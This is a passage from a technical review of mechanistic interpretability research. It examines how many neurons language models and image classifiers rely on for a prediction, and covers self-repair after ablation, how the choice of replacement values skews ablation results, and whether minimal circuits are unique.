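1. Generate a fake copy of each neuron's activations. The fakes have the same pattern of correlations as the real neurons but add no information about the score.
2. Measure how useful each real neuron and its fake are for predicting the score, and subtract the fake's result from the real one's.
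3. Select the neurons whose difference is above a cutoff. An irrelevant neuron is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so the number of large negative differences shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. Set the cutoff to keep that share below a chosen limit.

The guarantee covers precision, the share of selected neurons that belong to the blanket. If the limit on false positives is 10%, precision is at least 90% on average. Vu and colleagues set the precision between 0.9 and 0.98 for LeNet, a small digit classifier, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for VGG, a larger network. At 0.4, more than half of the selected neurons could be false positives. The guarantee also assumes that the joint distribution of the activations is known, but in practice Vu and colleagues have to estimate it. The method also has trouble choosing between highly correlated neurons.

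They tested the selection by adding noise to a layer while shielding the chosen neurons. In most of the tests on LeNet, accuracy fell less than when they shielded neurons chosen by four gradient-based methods. This supports the claim that the selected neurons carry much of the information the network uses for a class. However, it doesn't give a count for a single prediction, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's effect, because a neuron belongs to the blanket if it adds any information, however little.

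### Predicted and actual cost of removal

If scores were exact and neurons acted independently, removing a group would cost the sum of its members' scores. Oskin tested this on his main language model with the direct contributions behind his ranked lists. Each component adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. Its signed contribution is

contribution = activation × (effect of one unit of activation on the predicted token's score)

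with the divisor in the final normalisation held fixed. These contributions add exactly, so they give a definite prediction for any group.

| Top contributors removed | Actual fall in the token's score ÷ predicted fall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.47 |

Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components.

### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) recounts that Wang and colleagues found "backup" behaviour there among attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) then found that when they knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. They warned that ranking components by the total effect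 of knocking them out doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works.

Rushing and Nanda measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, but on average it made up for only part of the removed contribution, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

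Normalisation causes part of the effect, perhaps 30% by their estimate. Ablating a head usually shrinks the model's internal state, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the scores grow. Suppose the correct token's score is 12, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling factor is 1.02. The score after ablation is then 1.02 × (12 − 0.5) = 11.73, a fall of 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets nearly half of the drop. Multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, so this part of self-repair distorts score drops much more than flip counts.

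Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that erase some of what earlier components wrote. When the experimenter ablates an earlier component, these neurons have less to erase, so they erase less. Rushing and Nanda found that only a few neurons account for most of this effect on any one prompt, and that these neurons differ between prompts. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

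Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their account nothing switches on in response to damage, because the opposition was there all along and ablation only releases it. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation (λ = 1) to the activation they have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value (λ = −1), and measured what later components contributed at each step. The results mostly followed a straight line:

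contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a later neuron has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model it contributes −2, against the verdict. At the midpoint (λ = 0), where the core neurons no longer favour either answer, it contributes +1, so the margin recovers by 3 even though the neuron still follows the same rule.

Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of these, as in the example, and positive in the other 16, which means that those 16 passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. This is good evidence for a standing opposition in this task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the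 response in their experiments, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's.

If much of self-repair is linear in this way, a better score could predict it. Oskin's contributions leave out a component's effects through later ones, so they can't include the drop in opposition from those later components when it is removed. A gradient taken through the later components includes this drop, at least for small changes.

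### Comparing rankings

A score can be wrong about the size of each effect and still put the neurons in a useful order. To compare orderings, Oskin removed the top components from three lists and measured how specific the damage was:

specificity = fall in the predicted token's score ÷ average absolute change in the other tokens' scores

| Ranking used | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
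|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Ranking by signed contribution did best at every size. Ranking by absolute contribution places components that strongly lower the answer token's score near the top, and removing those can raise the score. Ranking by activation size picks out components that are very active whatever the answer is, so removing them disturbs the whole range of predictions.

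The signed ranking has a built-in advantage here because it orders components by their contribution to the score that the test is meant to lower. But it is not ideal for finding flips, because it measures how much a component raises the predicted token's score relative to the average token's, while a flip depends on the strongest competing token. A neuron that adds 3 to the scores of both the predicted token and its closest competitor would rank near the top, although removing it would not directly change which of the two scores higher.

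## How many neurons does an ordinary prediction need?

Oskin built his main model with the same design as GPT-2 Small and trained it on ordinary web text. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 feed-forward neurons and 768 attention channels, for a total of 46,080 components. He sampled predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3 and counted components in three ways.

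| Components that | Median number |
|---|---|
| carry 90 percent of the net contribution to the predicted token's score | 53 |
| change the answer when removed | 13 |
| sustain the answer when he zeroes the rest at that position | 8 |

The count of 53 comes from adding up contributions in the intact model, strongest first. For the counts of 13 and 8, he removed components and ran the model again.

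Random components had far less effect in both tests. Removing them changed at most 5 percent of predictions at any group size he tried, while removing the 128 strongest contributors changed nearly all. Eight random components sustained none of the 115 predictions for which his search had found a sustaining set.

The figure of 13 leaves out the 27 percent of predictions that did not change even when he removed all the components that accounted for the ninety percent. When he removed a fixed number of components across the whole sample, he had to remove 32 to change half of the predictions. The figure of 13 is still close to the average of 15.7 that Maini and colleagues found for clean images, though they counted whole channels.

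### What keeps running in the sustaining test

The sustaining test turns off components only at the last position in the text, where the model makes its prediction. All components stay on at earlier positions, and any attention channels among the eight can carry the results to the last position. If the text is "The capital of France is", much of the work of recalling Paris could happen at the word "France", and the test would not count the neurons that do it. The prediction may therefore need many more active components than the eight at the last position.

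In one of Oskin's examples, the text ends "When everything is going well then you just" and the model predicts "have". A simpler version of his search found a sustaining set of 18 components. Seven are attention channels, the only route by which the earlier words can reach the final position.

Some predictions stay the same even when every component at the position is off. The embedding, the list of numbers that represents the current word, still reaches the output, and sometimes it is enough to produce the prediction, as "United" might be for "States". Oskin excludes these predictions and calls their share the floor. The floor was 12 percent on his main model and between 0 and 5 percent on models from other developers. Including these predictions would lower the median, because his search returns a set of one component for each.

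Most sustaining sets depend on the rest of the text, so they aren't just switches for a particular word. When Oskin kept the same components on in a different text, where the intact model would give another answer, they produced the original word only 7 percent of the time.

### Ninety percent of which total?

The same contributions can give a count of 53, 11,974 or 23,971 neurons, depending on which total is used. The six-neuron example, with contributions of +4, +3, +2, +1, −3 and −2, shows why.

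| Total | 90 percent of it | Neurons needed, largest first | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net: 5 | 4.5 | +4, +3 | 2 |
| Positive contributions only: 10 | 9 | +4, +3, +2 | 3 |
| Absolute values: 15 | 13.5 | +4, +3, −3, +2, −2 | 5 |

Cancellation is much heavier in Oskin's main model, where the opposing contributions typically add up to twenty times the net. If the net is 1, the supporting contributions add up to 21 and the absolute values of all contributions add up to 41. A few dozen strong supporting neurons are enough to reach 90% of the net, but reaching 90% of the supporting total takes a quarter of the model's neurons, and reaching 90% of the absolute total takes half.

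Oskin argues for using the net figure. The roughly 46,000 components outside the 53 together supply only the last tenth of the score, and raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent increases the count by just 16 to 25 percent. He also checked whether the opposing contributions target particular words. For each of several models, he took 100 pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words, so that each prediction had a known alternative. Removing eight components that supported the predicted word changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of pairs. Removing eight that lowered the alternative's score made the model predict the alternative in only 8 to 26 percent, and opposition to the alternative was no stronger than opposition to an unrelated word.

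He concludes that most of the cancelling activity is upkeep, which moves information between layers and keeps it organised. A fixed linear formula applied to a layer's input accounts for about 74 percent of what the layer adds. When he replaced a single layer's output at the position with the formula's output, the answer stayed the same on a median of 92 percent of predictions.

The main objection to using the net is that it can make a contested prediction look simple. Suppose a seventh neuron contributes −4 in the example. The net drops from 5 to 1, ninety percent of which is 0.9, and the +4 neuron exceeds that alone. The count falls from two to one, even though the prediction is closer to flipping and involves more neurons. If the net is zero or negative, there is no sensible count. One of Oskin's failed training runs, which predicts text badly, needs just one component by this measure.

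The net total also doesn't determine which contributions cancelled which. Crediting +4 and +3 in the original example assumes that the opponents cancelled the weaker supporters. But −3 could just as well have cancelled +3, leaving +4, +2, +1 and −2, which also add up to 5.

The carrying components are not sufficient on their own either. Keeping only those components in the original GPT-2 preserved about half of the predictions. Oskin also traced the components that supply them, then the components that supply those, until he found no more. On his main model this gave 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the total. Removing them all changed 98 percent of predictions, while removing a random group of the same size changed 9 percent. Each step of the tracing uses a share of the net input, which was zero or negative for about a third of the components, so 736 is a rougher figure than 53.

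The net is a reasonable way to find the neurons whose direct effects most support an answer, but the count it gives is weak evidence of how many neurons the answer depends on. The counts of 13 and 8 are better evidence because they come from running the damaged model and hardly depend on the choice of total.

### Larger models

Oskin repeated the counts on twelve models from other developers. These models have 124 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The counts below are medians.

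| Model | Parameters | Carry 90% of net | Flip the answer | Sustain the answer | Sustaining sets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT | 125M | 31 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| SmolLM2 | 360M | 60 | 8 | 3 | 97 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 71 | 8 | 4 | 71 of 150 |
| Gemma-3 | 1B | 208 | 22 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B | 76 | 14 | 2 | 100 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
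| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 136 | 26 | 2 | 121 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 132 | 12 | 3 | 65 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 162 | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral | 7B | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The number of carrying components tends to rise with model size, though much more slowly than the models grow. Sustaining sets range from 2 to 16 components, and the two largest models each need only 2. However, the search often failed, finding a set for 60 of 150 predictions on Llama-3.2 1B and for about half on the larger Qwen2.5. If the search failed mostly on predictions that need bigger sets, the true medians are higher.

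On Gemma-3 1B, 49 of the 134 predictions for which the search succeeded needed just one component at their position. In 31 of those 49, the component was not the strongest contributor. A separate sample of 37 one-component predictions from the same model consisted mostly of punctuation and common words such as "in" and "and". A count of one is less surprising for these predictions because they are easy and the model was still running at earlier positions.

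Flipping an answer usually takes more components than sustaining it, but in OPT flipping takes 6 and sustaining takes 16. An answer that is easier to flip can also need more components to sustain it. Oskin also trained a variant of his main model that uses the sigmoid function to keep neuron activations and the values passed by attention between 0 and 1. Its answers flipped after 4 removals instead of 13, but needed 12 components to sustain them instead of 8.

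### Confidence

All of these counts describe fairly confident predictions. Oskin found that fewer components carry ninety percent of the net as the model's probability for its answer rises. Confident answers seem to get more of their score from a few large contributions. They also tend to have larger margins, so they don't necessarily flip after fewer removals.

The cutoff of 0.3 excludes many positions where several words could plausibly come next. If the trend continues below the cutoff, predictions there involve more components than the medians indicate. Two studies can also report different counts just because one sampled more confident predictions.

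### Neurons for a whole task

A set of neurons can also support a whole task. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. The examples are pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which need "are" and "is". Other templates put words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four templates, the researchers followed these steps:

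1. Score each neuron by its effect on the choice of verb, averaged over 300 training pairs.
2. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores and set the rest to their average activation.
3. On 40 new pairs, measure m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

They then compared the kept set C with the full model and with a model in which every neuron is at its average:

faithfulness = [m(only C kept) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

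completeness = [m(only C ablated) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

The numerator and denominator of each fraction are averages over the test examples. A perfect set of neurons has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the full preference for the correct verb, and a completeness of 0, because that preference disappears without it.

It is harder for a set of neurons to score well than to sustain the answer. In the six-neuron example, the full margin is 5 and the margin with nothing kept is 0. The +1 neuron sustains the answer alone, but its faithfulness is 1/5. The set {+4, +3} has a faithfulness of 7/5, which is too high because the set leaves out the neurons that push against the answer. The set {+4, +1} gets perfect scores because it adds up to 5 and the remaining neurons add up to 0. Averaging scores across sentences can also hide errors, because overshooting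 on some sentences can offset wrong answers on others.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness when they scored the neurons with RelP. The count also depends on where in the feed-forward block they measured. Each neuron first produces its own activation, and the output projection then mixes all the activations into the numbers that the block passes on. When they compared the two with integrated gradients, sets of individual activations were about a hundred times smaller than sets of mixed outputs at similar quality. They found the same difference in Gemma-2 2B. The network applies its nonlinear function separately to each activation but not to each mixed output, and they suggest that activations work better because this encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles.

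The 200 may include the same neuron more than once, because a neuron is counted separately at each position. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, one neuron in layer 19 is among the highest-scoring at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

This figure and Oskin's 8 come from very different tests. The 200 neurons cover all positions in the sentence and must preserve the size of a preference across many sentences, while the 8 cover one position and only have to keep one answer ranked first. But Arora and colleagues ablated only feed-forward neurons in this test, so attention still ran everywhere, which makes the preference easier to preserve.

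We also can't infer how many neurons a task depends on from the number a typical prediction depends on. In the models Oskin tested, 79 to 100 percent of the components in sustaining sets appeared in the set for only one of the sampled predictions, so pooling the sets for many predictions would produce a much larger group.

Some small groups of neurons recur across prompts. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B by linking neurons that repeatedly scored highly on the same prompts, then tested the groups on 10 million new prompts. On 10.3 percent of these, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the feed-forward contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 percent for random groups. Groups of at most 16 neurons did so on 6.7 percent. The full group that includes the six "an" neurons passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 percent of those ended in "an". The method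 may have missed small groups on the remaining prompts, so 10.3 percent is not an upper limit.

### Facts and whole texts

For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons whose contribution was above their cutoff, and selected by hand 23 with clearly relevant roles. Rescaling one of these changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Yavuz found subsets of one to eight neurons that changed the answers to two-step questions. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changing many neurons.

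The counts are far larger when the model has to predict a whole text well. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a Qwen model that sends each token through a few blocks of neurons, called experts. At every token, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9 percent.

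*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss and found that larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number per token rose about twentyfold.

Oskin found a very different trend, in which the largest models had some of the smallest sustaining sets. His test strips one position and checks only the top answer, while the loss test strips every position and penalises any drop in the probability of the correct next token, even where the model gives no token a high probability. The loss test also keeps the strongest activations without searching for a smaller set that works, so its counts may be well above the minimum.

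## Is the smallest set unique, and does it depend on how neurons are removed?

A count gives the size of the smallest set but doesn't identify which neurons are in it. In the six-neuron example, removing either {+4, +3} or {+4, +2} flips the answer, so the count is two, but neither pair is the only set the answer depends on. Likewise, when removing a chosen group of neurons from a real model changes its answer, removing a different group might change it too.

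*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the company Goodfire, contains such a case. Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons in large language models directly, without first breaking them down into other units. In one example, the model Qwen3-32B is given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The intact model answers "Scar". With 18 neurons related to the film removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

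Yavuz accepts that the group matters but asks whether 17 neurons, or even four, would have been enough, whether four different neurons could have done the same, and whether the group would affect another question. Goodfire's published account doesn't explain how the group's size was chosen or what replaced the neurons' activations. Yavuz couldn't fit Qwen3-32B on the available hardware, so the tests use models of about 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and don't include the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B. They cover every subset of the 12 shortlisted neurons and change activations only at the last position of the prompt.

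### A group that passes the usual checks

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin here is the right letter's lead over the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered it by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effect of zeroing several neurons together was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and lowered it by 24 percent on ten new questions.

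A further test by Yavuz gave no sign that the 12 neurons carried either the capital or the correct letter, even though the results above make the group look like part of how the model recalls capitals. When Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly moved, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and only 0.12 away from their average on the other questions. The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after the two options swapped places.

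The comparison with random neurons did not reveal this because it changes which neurons the experimenter zeroes, but not what replaces their activations. It shows that zeroing the chosen neurons does more damage than zeroing arbitrary ones, because the rest of the network relies on a steady signal from them. But a signal that is the same for every question can't make the model choose Paris on this one. To test whether the chosen neurons affect which answer the model gives, the experimenter has to replace their activations with those from a similar input with a different answer. Yavuz calls this a content-matched control.

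The control is also limited, because all the prompts were capital questions in one format. The neurons could still carry something the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. The study measured how much the margin fell when neurons were removed, not whether the prediction changed. Removing any subset of the 12 neurons reduced the original margin by less than half.

### Two-step questions

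The second study uses questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz calls this intermediate answer the bridge, and wrote 20 such questions to test three models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models got nearly all the individual steps right, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the full questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge. The neuron tests cover the questions each model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1, which leaves 11 each for Qwen and Llama and 10 for Gemma.

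This time Yavuz overwrote the 12 neurons with the values they take on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" A flip here means that the bridge scores higher than the right answer, even if another word scores higher than both.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated answer starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
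| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Overwriting the full group was rarely necessary to flip the answer. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect built up gradually as more neurons were overwritten, with no sudden change at any single neuron, and some subsets had a much larger effect than others of the same size.

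These groups are more specific to their question than the first group was. The subsets had almost the same order of strength on a rephrased version of the question. On its own question, a group typically lowered the margin by 152 to 189 percent, where 100 percent brings the margin to zero. When Yavuz applied a group to a different two-step question, using that question's own first step, the typical drop was only 9 to 18 percent, depending on the model.

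However, part of that drop doesn't depend on the bridge. Overwriting the neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent, roughly half of the full effect. Those values contain nothing about Simba, but they disrupt whatever the neurons were contributing to "Scar", which is enough to bring the two names nearly level.

In Goodfire's example too, if the model's usual mistake on such questions is to stop at the bridge, damaging the second step may be enough to produce "Simba", so the change of answer doesn't show that the removed neurons stored the name "Scar". Yavuz also selected separate groups of neurons to zero. Zeroing them mainly lowered the right answer's score, by a median of 5.4, and raised the bridge's by 2.7. Overwriting with first-step values lowered the right answer's score by 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1. On a question about the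 ocean that borders Portugal, Qwen answered "Portugal" after overwriting but still answered "The Atlantic Ocean" after zeroing.

The nearby wrong answer may also explain why so few neurons were enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changing many neurons, and they describe facts as recalled through several paths. A two-step question is easier to disrupt because the model has already computed a plausible wrong answer on the way to the right one.

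### Alternative sets and the margin

Yavuz found that in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's margin was small, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger one. In the other nine cases with a larger margin, any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron.

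Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen, so the split is only a pattern to test on new questions. On the seven questions that all three models solved, Qwen had the largest margins and the fewest alternatives, but some other difference between Qwen and the other two models could explain why it had fewer alternatives.

We should expect some relation with the margin from arithmetic alone. If effects add, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only when the group's total support is more than twice the margin. A group that contributes 6 could therefore contain two such subsets when the margin is 2, but not when it is 4. So the pattern could arise even if confident answers are organised in the same way inside the network as less confident ones. With a shortlist of 24 neurons instead of 12, some of the nine cases without alternatives might have had them.

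On average, subsets had about 80 percent of the effect predicted by summing their members' separate effects. Half of a group can therefore have more than half of the group's effect, which makes alternative sets easier to find than if the effects added up exactly.

The evidence for these counts is limited. Yavuz identified the pairs of disjoint subsets from scores alone, without having the model write out an answer. Yavuz did run that check on four subsets of four neurons for the Lion King question in Qwen. Each produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons. Rounding could shift an effect by up to half a point, which matters when a margin is close to zero. Yavuz also tested only one random group per question, and at most 11 questions per model.

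### Different searches, different sets

Sustaining sets also vary. When Oskin started his repair-and-cut search from random components, it found sets of the same typical size as before, but often with different members. He compared the two sets for each prediction using the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, so two sets of six that share three members score 3/9, or 0.33. His pairs scored 0.31, compared with 0.0004 for random sets of the same sizes. About half of the pairs shared at least half of their members, and a fifth shared none.

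Disjoint sustaining sets are easier to find than disjoint flipping sets. In the six-neuron example, each of the four positive neurons sustains the answer alone, so there are four disjoint sustaining sets, but no two disjoint sets can each flip the answer. Oskin's restarts therefore don't show that his predictions also have alternative flipping sets.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative sets in GPT-2 using the name-completion task. They counted connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not neurons. After finding one set of connections that performed the task with all others zeroed, they searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice the roughly 46 that two random selections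 of those sizes would share.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. Even without the penalty, only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one set appeared in all 20. With the penalty, only 11 of 7,382 did. They take this as evidence against a core that every solution needs, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common. With only the 11 shared connections left on, the network still chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

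Within those 11, the researchers found three connections that alone reached 86.7 percent. The three form a single path from the input through the first feed-forward block and one late attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. The model presumably has other routes to the right name that use some of the same connections. When the researchers barred all three from the search, no set reached 80 percent on the whole task. But when they split the task by the order in which the names appear, they found good sets for each half that used none of the three. So whether a part of the network looks indispensable can depend on how broadly researchers define the task.

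How much the sets overlap also depends on how strict the test is. With Edge Pruning, a different search method, sets from different starting points overlapped by at least 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. When they only had to get the names right, the overlap was as low as 6 percent. A looser test lets more sets pass, and checking only whether the top answer flips or stays the same is a very loose test.

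Oskin's main model also has about 5 × 10³² possible sets of eight components to choose from. Chen and colleagues prove that if contributions roughly add, sets with little overlap must exist, because so many combinations add up to nearly the same total. The small differences between these totals fall within the margin.

In a tiny network, researchers can list every set of neurons that works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that compute it perfectly on their own. Some of these contain smaller working sub-networks, so there are fewer than 85 minimal sets, but the researchers report that choosing the sparsest still left more than one explanation. When they trained networks of a fixed size on more logical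 functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell until there were about four functions, so spare capacity may be one reason that several explanations exist. It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, which are much larger and more complex.

Méloux and colleagues argue that non-uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict or control what a network does. It also doesn't affect the minimum number of neurons, which is the same however many sets reach it. But it does mean that finding eight neurons that are enough to produce an answer does not show that the answer is in those eight. If they are disabled, the network may still give the same answer using others.

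### Zeros, averages and values from other inputs

The effect of removing a neuron depends on what value replaces its activation. Using zero shows what happens if the neuron is silent. Using its average shows what happens if it no longer distinguishes this input from others. Using its value on another input, called resampling, shows what happens if it responds as though to that input. Suppose two neurons each add their activation directly to the margin. One has a steady activation, like those in the capital study, and the other has an activation of 3 on one question in ten and 0 on the rest.

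| | Steady neuron | Selective neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on this question | 2.6 | 3 |
| Average activation | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Activation on another question | 2.4 | 0 |
| Fall in margin with zero | 2.6 | 3 |
| Fall in margin with the average | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Fall in margin with the other question's value | 0.2 | 3 |

The choice of removal method hardly matters for the selective neuron, whose most common value is already zero, but it matters a lot for the steady one. The steady neuron never comes near zero in normal use, so setting it to zero gives later layers inputs they didn't meet in training, which may cause some of the damage.

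Averages don't fully avoid this problem, because the selective neuron's average is 0.3, a value it never takes. A resampled value is always one the neuron produces, but it may not fit with the unchanged neurons, which are still responding to the original question. The result also depends on which other input the value comes from, so one draw isn't enough. If the experimenter picks an input that favours a particular rival, as Yavuz did with the first-step questions, the new value can add support for that rival as well as remove support for the original answer. If the selective neuron were at −2 on such an input, overwriting it would lower the margin by 5 instead of 3, and flipping the answer would take fewer neurons.

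In his flipping test, Oskin replaced the same components with zeros, averages and resampled values in turn. The shares of predictions that changed were within seven percentage points of each other. He attributes this to the size of the contributions, which are lost whatever replaces them. Size can't be the whole reason, because replacing a large but steady contribution with its average preserves it. His top contributors probably behave more like the selective neuron, since in eleven models from other developers, 71 to 82 percent of the components that carried a prediction did so for only one of the predictions he sampled.

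Sustaining sets should be more sensitive than flipping sets to the choice of replacement, because the experimenter replaces almost everything at the position rather than a dozen components. In the six-neuron example, suppose the −3 and −2 neurons are steady and the four positive ones average zero. Replacing removed neurons with their averages then leaves the combined −5 in place. The +1 neuron can no longer sustain the answer alone, and neither can the +4 neuron, so the smallest sustaining set grows from one neuron to two, such as +4 and +3. The smallest flipping set still has two neurons.

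Oskin tested this with a replacement meant to keep the network closer to its normal state. For each layer, he filled in the value that the fixed linear formula predicts from the layer's input, then added back the outputs of the components he kept. With the simpler of his two searches, the median sustaining set had 18 components, compared with 16 when he used zeros. He left out the quarter of predictions that the formula got right without any components. The similar sizes suggest that his small sets aren't just a product of blanking out the position, though the test doesn't show how large the sets would be with averages or resampled values.

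In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the choice of replacement values changed the count sixfold. They used an older method, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. On the name-completion task, with the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when the replacement values came from altered prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros. An altered prompt shares much with the original, including its grammar, so removing connections that carry only the shared information has little effect. Zeroing removes that information too, so many more connections appear to matter.

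The sets also looked less unique with zeros. The researchers reran ACDC, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer. With altered prompts, 29 percent of the connections kept in at least one run were kept in every run, compared with 4 percent with zeros.

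## Do memorised and mislabelled examples flip after fewer removals?

A flip count depends on the search and on the replacement values, so a count of five means little by itself. Comparing counts from the same search on two groups of examples can still be informative.

### Networks that memorise lose accuracy sooner

The first evidence concerned whole networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with varying fractions of the labels shuffled. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They then zeroed more and more units in each of ten random orders, measuring accuracy on the training set as they went. They drew units from every layer of the digit network, but only from the last three layers of the other two.

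Before any removals, every network labelled its training set almost perfectly. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost that accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels, though accuracy didn't always fall faster with more shuffling. In the two smaller networks, adding random noise to every unit also reduced accuracy more when the labels had been shuffled.

The pattern also appears without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the real CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five networks that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. For another 192 networks with various training settings, they plotted accuracy against the number of units removed and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when accuracy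 holds up through more removals. The rank correlation between this area and accuracy on new images was 0.914. When they drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the five best 83 percent of the time.

Morcos and Barrett (2018) sum this up in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* by calling networks that generalise better "harder to break". Robustness and generalisation are correlated, but one may not cause the other, because the learning rate or another setting could affect both.

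The number of removals a network can withstand also depends on how it was trained. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. Networks trained with it withstood the removal of about that share of their units, whatever labels they were trained on. Beyond that share, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network could copy its information into just enough extra units to survive the dropout.

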